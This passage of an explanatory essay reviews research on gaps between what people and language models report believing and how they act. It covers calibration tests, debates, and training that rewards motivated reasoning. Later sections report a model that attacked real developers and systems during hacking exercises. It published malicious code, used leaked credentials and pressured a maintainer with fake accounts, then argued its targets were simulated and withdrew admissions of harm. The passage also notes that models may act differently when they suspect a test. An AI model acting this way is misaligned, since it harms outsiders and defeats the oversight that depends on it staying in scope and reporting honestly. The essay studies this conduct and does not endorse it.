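| Feeling of competence | Raises bets on familiar subjects and lowers bets on unfamiliar ones | Price both sides of a bet; compare equally familiar subjects |
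| Ambiguity aversion | Makes any event with unknown odds look less likely than the person believes | Have people bet on both sides |
| Risk aversion | Moves reports under the quadratic rule towards 50% | Use matching probabilities, or measure attitudes to risk separately |
| Hedging | Moves bets towards the outcome that would otherwise cost the person money | Pay for only one of the two decisions |
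| Wish to appear consistent | Narrows the gap | Disguise the bet, or ask different people for statements and bets |
| Random error | Creates gaps in both directions; misleads when researchers select people with extreme answers | Repeat the questions; use a comparison group |

### What a gap reveals about one person

A fairly good test will still flag mostly the wrong people if divided beliefs are uncommon. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a divided belief about something they have a motive to distort, and a test flags anyone whose statement is much more self-serving than their bet. The test catches 60 of the 100, but for reasons such as those in the table it also flags 15% of the other 900, which is 135 people. Only 60 of the 195 people it flags, or 31%, have a divided belief.

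Suppose the researchers had randomly assigned the motive, and another 1,000 people took the same test without it. If none of them has a divided belief, the test will flag 15% of them, or 150. The motive therefore produced 45 extra flags in the first group. Each person with a divided belief is 45 percentage points more likely to be flagged than anyone else (60% against 15%), so the researchers can estimate that the first group contains 45 / 0.45 = 100 such people.

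With groups of this size, chance alone gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval from about 27 to 173. The estimate also assumes that the motive doesn't make people lie, since the test would flag many liars too. The researchers would also need to know that the test catches 60% of divided beliefs, which is hard to establish without a group of people already known to have them.

With the comparison group, the researchers know that about 60 of the 195 flags are correct, but they don't know which ones, so each flagged person still has only a 31% chance of having a divided belief.

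Testing the 195 people again would help if the mistakes were random. The second test would flag 36 of the 60 people with divided beliefs and about 20 of the other 135, so 64% of those flagged twice would have a divided belief. But some causes of false flags are stable. A woman who sincerely rates her own ability highly but dislikes unknown odds will probably bet below her stated belief both times. To show that her flag was false, the researchers would need a different kind of test, such as asking her to bet on both sides.

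## Tests of whether language models act on the beliefs they report

Retesting is much easier with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than with a person. Researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers. In people, the wish to appear consistent narrows the gap between what they say and how they bet. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by asking for the statement in one conversation and the bet in another. But Dana's bet reveals what she thinks of Luis because she wants the 10 euros, and researchers can't assume that a model wants anything they could offer it.

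### What a model could have at stake

Suppose a researcher describes Luis to a model, and it says there is a 30% chance that he shared. In a separate conversation, she offers it a choice between 10 euros if Luis shared and a lottery with a 40% chance of paying 10 euros. It picks the bet on Luis. If Dana made that choice, we could infer that she put the chance at 40% or more. But the model receives no money either way, and it may have chosen the bet on Luis because that option came first, or because people in the texts it learned from usually stand by their colleagues.

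The researcher could tell the model to win as much as possible, but its choices would then depend on how well it follows instructions as well as on what it believes. Most experiments do this, using dollars or points that exist only in the prompt. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) invented a currency for a fictional prediction market to see whether betting would make models' forecasts more accurate and show how confident the models were.

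A model's choice can also have consequences within a conversation. A model that accepts a job may have to do it, and its mistakes then remain in the conversation when it makes later choices.

Training a language model on the results of its bets is the closest equivalent to having it bet real money. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If they scored bets this way, a bad bet would change the model itself. But the training would also teach the model how to bet, and perhaps what to say, so it could alter what researchers wanted to measure. None of the experiments described below trained models on their bets.

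### Tests that work whatever the model wants

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require researchers to know a model's preferences. They describe a patient and ask the model how likely she is to have a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask for a diagnosis. They then compare both answers with the truth, which the model never sees.

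One test looks for leftover information. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. When asked for diagnoses, it says that 40 of the patients are ill. If its reports contained everything it had worked out, those 40 would be no more likely to be ill than the rest, so about 12 of them should have the disease. Suppose instead that 24 do, compared with 6 of the other 60. The model's choices have separated patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 10% risk, although it reported the same number for both groups. In symbols, a model passes only if

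P(ill | report, choice) = P(ill | report).

A model can pass the test even if its reports are inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients had heart disease, the model's 30% would be far too low, but it would still pass as long as half of each group was ill. The result also doesn't depend on whether the model is averse to risk, puts extra weight on not missing a case, or sometimes chooses at random, because none of these would help it pick out the sick patients from among those with the same report.

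The test assumes that the model's preferences depend only on its diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. A model that tended to diagnose heart disease in old men, regardless of its beliefs about them, would also identify more of the sick patients. Yamin and colleagues argue that no observation could distinguish such a preference from a belief, so they count it as part of the belief.

The other test checks that choices shift steadily with the reported probability. Let q(a) be how often the model takes action a at a given reported probability, and let d(a) be how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if she is well. As the reported probability rises, the sum of q(a) × d(a) over all the actions should never fall. Here is an invented example with three possible actions:

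| Reported chance of illness | Says "well" | Declines to decide | Says "ill" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.8 |

The last column sets d at 0 for "well", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "ill". Researchers don't know the model's real values, so a computer searches for the values that make the smallest step between rows as large as possible. The result here is 0.3, and any result above zero is a clear pass. A negative result means that the choices move the wrong way between at least two rows, whatever the model's values are.

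A model that reported random numbers and made random choices would pass the leftover-information test, because its choices would reveal nothing about the patients. That is why the steady-shift test is needed as well. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model satisfies both conditions exactly when nobody could distinguish its behaviour from that of some nearly rational agent who believed the reports. By "nearly rational" they mean an agent who chooses the frequencies q that maximise

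sum of q(a) × (expected value of a) − C(q),

where the penalty C can lead the agent to spread its choices over several actions instead of always taking the best one.

Because these tests make no assumptions about preferences, they can miss consistent misreporting. For example, a model might always report half the probability it believes, saying 30% when it believes 60% and 20% when it believes 40%. Its reports would still contain all its information, since anyone could double them, and its choices would still shift steadily. It would pass both tests and look like an honest agent that is unusually worried about missing a case. The tests would also miss it if Dana shaded every estimate by the same amount. Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests "would not rule out deliberate misreporting or deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent", but halving every report would not take much sophistication.

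### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues asked models whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real data, and the other two came from probability models built by a pediatrician. The researchers asked about 200 cases for each task, five times per case. They tested GPT-5 with either minimal or extensive reasoning before it answered, along with DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

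All 16 combinations of task and model failed the leftover-information test. The researchers measured how much information the reports left out by training a separate program to predict who was ill, first from the model's report alone and then from the report and the model's choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the program's squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

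| Model | Reduction in error from adding the choice | Clear passes on the steady-shift test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The stronger models' reports left out little, except on heart disease, where adding the choices of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reduced the error by between 10% and 22%. In half of the 16 combinations, adding the choice did not clearly reduce the error.

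Nine combinations clearly passed the steady-shift test. Six more were borderline, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

A model can fail the leftover-information test without hiding anything. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reported probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If a model usually puts a patient's risk at 40% but happens to report 30%, its choice will probably still reflect the 40%, and so contain information that the report doesn't.

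The researchers also approximated an accuracy incentive by telling models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, as in the quadratic rule. The reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed by about as much as they usually varied. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed by about 22 points, more than twice their usual variation. But the score had no consequences, so only the instruction itself could have given a model more reason to be honest.

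### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a single report is a noisy measure of what a model believes, researchers can ask in many ways and look for a common cause behind the answers. Smolin and Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), using nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers in separate conversations: a numerical probability, two rougher judgements of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

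They assume that one number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. For each kind of decision,

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α reflects how readily the model says yes to that kind of question and β how strongly its answer depends on z. They set the scale so that the model's reported probability equals z on average. They then inferred z from some of a model's answers about a new case and used it to predict the others.

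For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the reported probability alone achieved more than 90% of this predictive performance. Less capable models were harder to predict, and their reports were poorer summaries of the belief behind their answers.

Smolin and Wilder also tried representing a model's belief with two numbers instead of one, but the predictions hardly improved. If the models had reported one belief and acted on another, the second number should have helped. This is evidence against such a split, at least on subjects where a model has no reason to have one.

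The most capable models came close to passing the leftover-information test when it was repeated with the inferred belief in place of a single report. This is consistent with random variation having caused some of the failures in the medical tasks. However, the comparison favors the models because the inferred belief is based partly on their decisions.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, which presented the same choice in different words. Here is one set for a patient who may have kidney disease:

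- Screen her if the chance that she has it is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen her, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy person.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if she has it and loses 1 point if she does not.

If p is the chance that she has the disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to screening, so a model that follows the instructions should say yes to all three for the same patients. Because the instructions fix the cut-off, this design can also detect a model that reports half the probability it acts on, since it would screen patients for whom it had reported a chance of only 10%.

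GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cut-offs Smolin and Wilder show, stayed closest to the instructed values, and its cut-offs changed little with wording. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at higher confidence. One of them might report a 25% chance of kidney disease and agree to screen the patient, but decline the bet. A researcher who saw only the report and the refusal to bet might conclude that the model privately thought the disease less likely than it had said. The agreement to screen suggests that the model was responding to the word "bet". Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain such refusals.

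Asking for the statement and the choice in separate conversations also has a drawback, because models often reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning partly depends on chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several passages of reasoning about the same case and then answer several times from each one. Typically, about half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. A model that reports 30% in one conversation and acts on 50% in another may therefore have reached two different conclusions and would have reported each one faithfully at the time. Asking for both the statement and the choice after the same passage of reasoning would remove this source of disagreement.

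### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in earlier experiments, reported in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They questioned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for a probability and by calculating how strongly the model favoured "true" over "false" as its next word. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the crowd's forecast as a market price and asked it to bet up to $100 of imaginary money in line with its own estimate.

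In one version, the model's goal was to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. If its estimate p is above the market price m, it should then bet the fraction

(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its money on the event. With an estimate of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, that comes to $18.30. Pal and colleagues gave models credit just for betting on the correct side, so that poor arithmetic wouldn't count against them. Even so, no model's bets matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

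Most of the models could do the calculation, since all except the small Gemma 2 9B consistently bet on the correct side when the market offered odds on a fair coin. They may still have had trouble understanding the bet when they had to supply the probability themselves. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when a brief prompt asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its own answers, it offered even odds 81% of the time.

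Random error can't fully explain the mismatches, because a model that bet at random would pick the correct side about half the time. The bets also mostly went the same way whether the goal was to maximise wealth or its logarithm. Something therefore seems to have pushed them in a particular direction. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since the example that Pal and colleagues print shows the calculation only for a bet on "yes". Learning the market price shouldn't have reversed the bets, because moving an estimate part of the way towards the price should only make a bet smaller.

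Pal and colleagues also tested actions that don't involve odds. They let models look up the answers to trivia questions when unsure, and in another experiment they told models that their answers were wrong. On a scale where +1 means a model always stands by its confident answers more than its doubtful ones, and 0 means no relationship, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers measured its confidence by the probability of its next word, but 0.59 when they used how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts. At least some of the gap between models therefore came from how the researchers measured confidence.

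They offer two explanations for their results and think both probably apply. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that weaker models may instead have something like a consistent belief but translate it unreliably into probabilities and odds. The same results also suggest that the gap has narrowed in newer models, although the two studies used different questions and measures.

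### Accepting work with a risk of failure

In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to take on programming jobs. Each job paid an imaginary $1 if the code was correct and cost $1 if it was not. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, it wrote the code and then learned whether the code worked. The researchers chose the jobs so that every model could do half of them and none could do the rest.

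All the models were overconfident, predicting success more than half the time. Some accepted fewer jobs after failing, but all remained somewhat overconfident. Their decisions mostly followed their predictions. For each model, a simple cut-off in the stated chance of success, which could vary with the model's earnings so far, correctly predicted most of its decisions.

In Barkan and colleagues' test, the models' decisions agreed with their overconfident estimates, so comparing the two would not have revealed the overconfidence. In a person, this would resemble a fully adopted belief or an honest error. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates and decisions came from separate conversations, because the researchers asked for both in the same reply, with the estimate first. A model that had just written "80%" could base its decision on that number even if it had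 made the number up.

The cut-offs also show why unknown preferences matter. A model that cared only about average profit would accept any job with a better than even chance of success. The models were more cautious than that, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that they were averse to risk. Suppose a model with no earnings so far accepts jobs only when it puts its chance above 70%. If gaining $1 is worth 1 to it and losing $1 is worth −L, then it is indifferent when

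0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × L = 0,

so L is about 2.3, and a loss matters 2.3 times as much as a gain. But a model with no aversion to risk would make the same choices if it said 70% whenever it really judged its chance to be 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, learned to accept only about half of the jobs, while its stated confidence fell much less. It may have been cautious, or its decisions may have taken account of its failures better than its statements did. The instructions had also told it to be more careful after failing. Offering it gambles with known odds, as Bruhin and colleagues did with people, would help to separate these explanations.

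### Hidden cards and small models

Games are useful here because their rules set how many points each outcome is worth. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three fairly small models play five simple games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and a bluffing game with dice. After each move, they asked the model in a separate call what it thought its opponent was hiding, without showing it the move it had just made. They then computed which moves would be best if that belief were right.

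Across about 1.2 million decisions, the models' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs between 39% and 53% of the time. Random moves would have been best responses between 36% and 38% of the time. In some games, a model made the same move regardless of the information it was shown, so any agreement with its beliefs was a coincidence. Where moves mostly did depend on the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5-14B, 17 points above for Mistral-Nemo and 4 points below for OLMo-2-13B. The people in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment beat chance by about as much as Qwen and Mistral did, though they played different games.

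Kingston and colleagues describe this as inconsistent behaviour and make no claim about what the models believed internally. When they asked a model for a belief, they told it to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, but when they asked for a move, they said nothing about the opponent. A model could therefore have answered both requests sensibly and still appeared to contradict itself. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones, and none had been trained to reason at length.

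### Inconsistency without a motive

In all these experiments, models sometimes said one thing and did another, but the researchers never gave a model a reason to prefer one belief over another. A model gained nothing by thinking that a patient had colic or that an opponent held a low card. The programming jobs came closest to providing such a reason, because it was flattering for the models to overestimate their own chances of success. But accurate predictions would have earned them more, and nobody tested whether they would have been less overconfident about another model's chances.

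The gaps therefore show how far a model's statements and choices can diverge when it has no motive to deceive itself. To look for self-deception, researchers would have to test the same model with and without such a motive.

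## Language models with a reason to hold a belief

A language model can have a reason to reach a particular conclusion even if it doesn't want anything the way a person wants money. It may have been told to argue one side, it may have been rewarded in training for one kind of answer, or it may be able to finish a task only if some claim is true. Researchers have studied models in all three situations, but they have rarely compared a model's conclusions with those it reaches from the same evidence when nothing depends on the answer.

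### Debates in which both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran debates on six policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model gave a "bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained it in a text its opponent couldn't see. The researchers told the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts but paid out nothing, so these bets are really stated beliefs.

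In 60 debates between different models, the average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which each model wrote before seeing its opponent's case, to 83.3% by the end. A strong model facing a weak one could reasonably be confident of winning, but both sides can't reasonably be confident, and in 61.7% of these debates both finished above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, which rules out a difference in ability.

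| Opponent | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with both bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, with the model told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

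Each bet implies a probability that the side proposing the motion will win. By this measure, two equally capable copies disagree by an average of 28 percentage points after the opening speeches and 50 after the closing speeches, although they have read almost the same debate.

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study of American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, about the same as the copies' opening bets. But the college debaters' estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets in debates between different models. The models also had no money at stake, whereas Schwardmann and colleagues paid tournament debaters for accuracy.

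It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from having a side. Prasad and Nguyen had AI judges pick the winners of the debates between different models, but the judges disagreed with one another, and the same judge could give one debate different verdicts. Prasad and Nguyen also note that 70% is roughly what people mean by "likely", and models may produce similar numbers whenever a question's wording favors a yes. If so, a model asked about its opponent's chance of winning might also say 70%. Comparing the debaters' bets with estimates of each debater's chances from models without a side would help separate these explanations.

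By the closing speech, a model has written three speeches for its own side, and its confidence may rise simply because its next estimate follows from them, without any wish to win. When a prompt told models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might, their bets rose only from 67% to 70%. One-sided attention therefore seems to explain much of the rise, as it may explain some of the bias in human debaters.

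The models' private explanations contained a number only 40% to 50% of the time. Among copies described as equally capable, 17.6% of these numbers did not match the bet, and most of the mismatched bets were too high. Making the bets public raised the mismatch rate only to 20.4% and barely changed the average bet, so there is little sign that models were bluffing to impress an opponent. The word "bet" may have caused some of the mismatches, because someone who cares only about average profit and is 60% sure of winning at even odds has good reason to stake more than 60 dollars out of 100.

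### Training that rewards one answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) created a motive through reinforcement learning, which is training on scored answers. They trained every version from the same small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests, and others for recommending a risky option over a safe one or an immediate payment over a larger delayed one. They also trained versions to prefer safety and delay. Then they gave each version written principles that called for the opposite of what its training had rewarded, and had it reason about them.

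As training went on, the models followed the principles less and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change. To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning on a five-point scale from genuine to motivated. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the larger model's.

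This is stronger evidence than the debates because two versions of the same model were trained with opposite rewards, one towards safety and the other towards risk. When asked for the opposite of what it was trained towards, each version argued its way around the request. Since both began as the same model, the rewards must have caused the difference.

It is less clear that the rewards changed a belief. Recommending money now over more money later may express a preference rather than a view about facts. The prompts for the risk and payment tasks also asked the model what it thought the correct response was before it worked through the principles. A model that had learned to give one answer then had to write an explanation connecting that answer to principles that supported a different one. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could see the principles from the start. They also tried prompts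 that didn't ask for an answer first, and usually saw the same trend, though it was less smooth.

Another of their results suggests a way to test whether a model believes its justification. They asked the original, untrained Llama whether the trained models' answers complied with the principles. For a growing number of answers, it detected the violation when it read only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also read the reasoning. (The larger Gemini model almost never made this mistake.) Llama could therefore detect these violations before its training. If a trained version could still detect them in a new conversation, its justification would look like text it had learned to put around a rewarded answer. If it no longer could, the training would have changed its judgement as well. Howe and Carroll's experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

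Models don't seem to copy human motivated reasoning by default. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no assigned personality, and reports that the models did not reproduce the human pattern. But a model that doesn't share people's political loyalties may still lean towards conclusions that its training or task makes useful.

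### Real targets that a model called simulated

Two incidents in 2026 accidentally gave a reason of this kind to Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In both, the model was doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The task included attacking simulated targets but not real outsiders, so the model had an incentive to conclude that whatever it was attacking was simulated.

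Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

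Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had clearly read only 1% of them that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the system was real for the other 27%.

The copies had no task to finish, but they also hadn't read that there was no internet access, so part of the difference could be reasonable. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was three times as likely on the real internet. After one result, the odds would still be 33 to 1 in favour of a simulation. After ten independent results, they would be about 600 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The model took nearly 1,900 actions, so an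 honest expectation explains its early statements better than its late ones. To keep believing in a simulation, it had to suppose that the simulation was extraordinarily faithful, and it did write that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

The model's answers also moved away from the evidence as the task went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time the model published the package.

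The other incident happened during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately left internet access on. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the model at one point reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

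In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was a real person. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They point out that Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

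A model that honestly expected a simulation would also make most of its mistakes by calling real things simulated. But here too, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on. Another model reviewed 25 replays and judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and towards a link in one.

### Attacks that continued when the answers changed

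If Mythos 5 attacked because it had wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, correcting that conclusion should have stopped it. Both teams tested this by replaying the incidents with edited evidence and simulated tools.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave the model a summary of its work so far, with up to 16 added details indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let it carry on or asked it about the situation. With about four of these details, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 replays, counting preparations as part of the attack. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

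Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Anthropic's replays also compared what a model wrote with what it did. Anthropic added signs that the target was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when Anthropic told it outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

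This is nearly the reverse of Dana's case. Her statement excused her, while her bet was closer to what her colleagues thought. Mythos 5 gave the more accurate account when asked directly, but its actions fitted the convenient one. The attack alone doesn't show that the model privately thought the maintainer was simulated, because it could have believed the maintainer was real and given too little weight to the harm. To treat the attack as a bet that reveals a belief, a researcher would need to know how strongly harm to outsiders affects the model's choices.

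### Task focus, context and training

Much of the behaviour looks like a failure to stop, regardless of what the model concluded. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had followed it. In AISI's replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and a model that never considers such harm doesn't need a comforting belief about it.

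In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down, and went on to break into unrelated systems. In replays, Anthropic offered the model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It took the offer every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This shows that pressure to finish the task was driving its actions. To show that the pressure was also distorting its beliefs, researchers would need to find that the model read the same evidence more accurately when it had the offer.

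The gap between answers and actions could also come from attention. A model considers harm when asked about it, but focuses on the next step when it is partway through a hacking task. Anthropic's follow-up questions produced evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. The closest parallel in the two investigations to a person talking herself into something is an exchange in which Mythos 5 first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, though it had received no new evidence.

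Some of the answers may have misreported what the models believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. This is similar to giving Dana an anonymous form. But a promise of privacy may hint that there is something to confess, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large. The internal research model's confessions are even harder to interpret. It at least partly conceded bias in all its answers, but the question described the bias and asked whether the model agreed.

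Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whichever conclusion lets them complete a task. Howe and Carroll's experiment makes this plausible. Anthropic looked for the cause in its own training and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. More training on how to behave well reduced the bias.

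Newer models behaved better in AISI's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Claude models also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), so the improvement may not carry over to situations they don't think are tests.

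There is a fairly strong case that these models handled evidence in a way that favoured continuing. The case that they attacked *because* of a belief formed in this way is much weaker, since moderate changes in what Mythos 5 said about its targets barely affected what it did.

### Randomising which conclusion pays

A better experiment would randomly assign which conclusion helps a model finish its task, then look for effects outside the task. Researchers could invent 200 companies and write a file of mixed evidence about whether each one delivers on time. They would then train two copies of the same model on purchasing jobs. For each company, one copy could finish its job only by placing an order, which its instructions allowed only if the company was reliable. The other could finish only by cancelling a contract, which its instructions allowed only if the company was unreliable. A coin toss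 for each company would decide which copy got which job. Training would reward finished jobs and would not score statements or bets about reliability.

A model's motive for holding a belief has to come from training, because a model usually keeps only what it learned in training from one conversation to the next. If the motive came only from a prompt, a new conversation would erase any belief along with the motive. Passing the model's notes to the new conversation wouldn't solve this, because slanted notes could mislead even a reader with no motive.

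After training, the researchers would open new conversations, supply a company's file, and ask each copy how likely the company is to deliver on time. In other new conversations, they would supply the same file and offer a choice that depends on punctuality without asking about it, such as whether to rent a spare warehouse for a month. Stating the cost of each mistake would fix the chance of late delivery at which renting becomes worthwhile. The two copies could then differ in several ways:

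- If their statements differ but their choices don't, they have learned what to say about the company, or they have something like a divided belief.
- If both differ, and by similar amounts, the result fits a fully adopted belief.
- If only their choices differ, asking for their beliefs would miss the distortion, and the pattern would resemble the hacking replays.
- If neither differs, but each copy still argues for the useful conclusion while doing its job, the bias belongs to the task and does not outlast it.

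If each invented company also had a delivery record that the copies never saw, researchers could use Yamin and colleagues' tests to check whether the choices contained information missing from the statements.

Asking each copy the same question many times would make small effects detectable. If a copy's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 100 answers from each copy, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4 points. A 5-point difference over a single company would then be easy to detect, whereas a human debater could hardly argue enough motions to reveal a personal bias of that size. But asking the same two copies again can't show whether they differ because of the reward or because of chance variation in training. Separating those causes would take many companies, each with its own coin toss, and several training runs.

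The researchers would also have to distinguish a belief about a company from a habit of favouring it. Some of the choices should therefore give a copy that thinks well of the company a reason to spend less on it. For example, a copy that expects the company's standard deliveries to arrive on time should decline to pay extra for express delivery, while a copy that has only learned to send the company business should buy the express service.

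## What lie detectors and truth probes can and cannot catch

A purchasing model that declines express delivery may believe that the standard service is punctual, or it may have picked up a habit that the researchers didn't think of. Any choice leaves some doubt of this kind. It would be simpler to look for the belief itself in a person's bodily reactions or a language model's internal activity, which is what internal mismatch detectors are meant to do.

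Suppose a perfect detector could read the probability Dana privately assigns to Luis having shared. She says 30%. If she is lying, or if her belief is divided, the detector might read 70%, which conflicts with her answer. But if she has fully convinced herself, it will read 30%, just as it would if someone else had misled her. The detector compares what Dana says with what she believes, not with what Luis did, so it can't catch a false belief she sincerely holds. If von Hippel and Trivers are right that self-deception evolved to hide the signs of lying, we should expect lie detectors to fail in such cases.

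A perfect detector would therefore sort the four states of mind into the same two pairs as a perfect bet. Using both is worthwhile only because real detectors and real bets go wrong for different reasons.

### Voices that people failed to recognise

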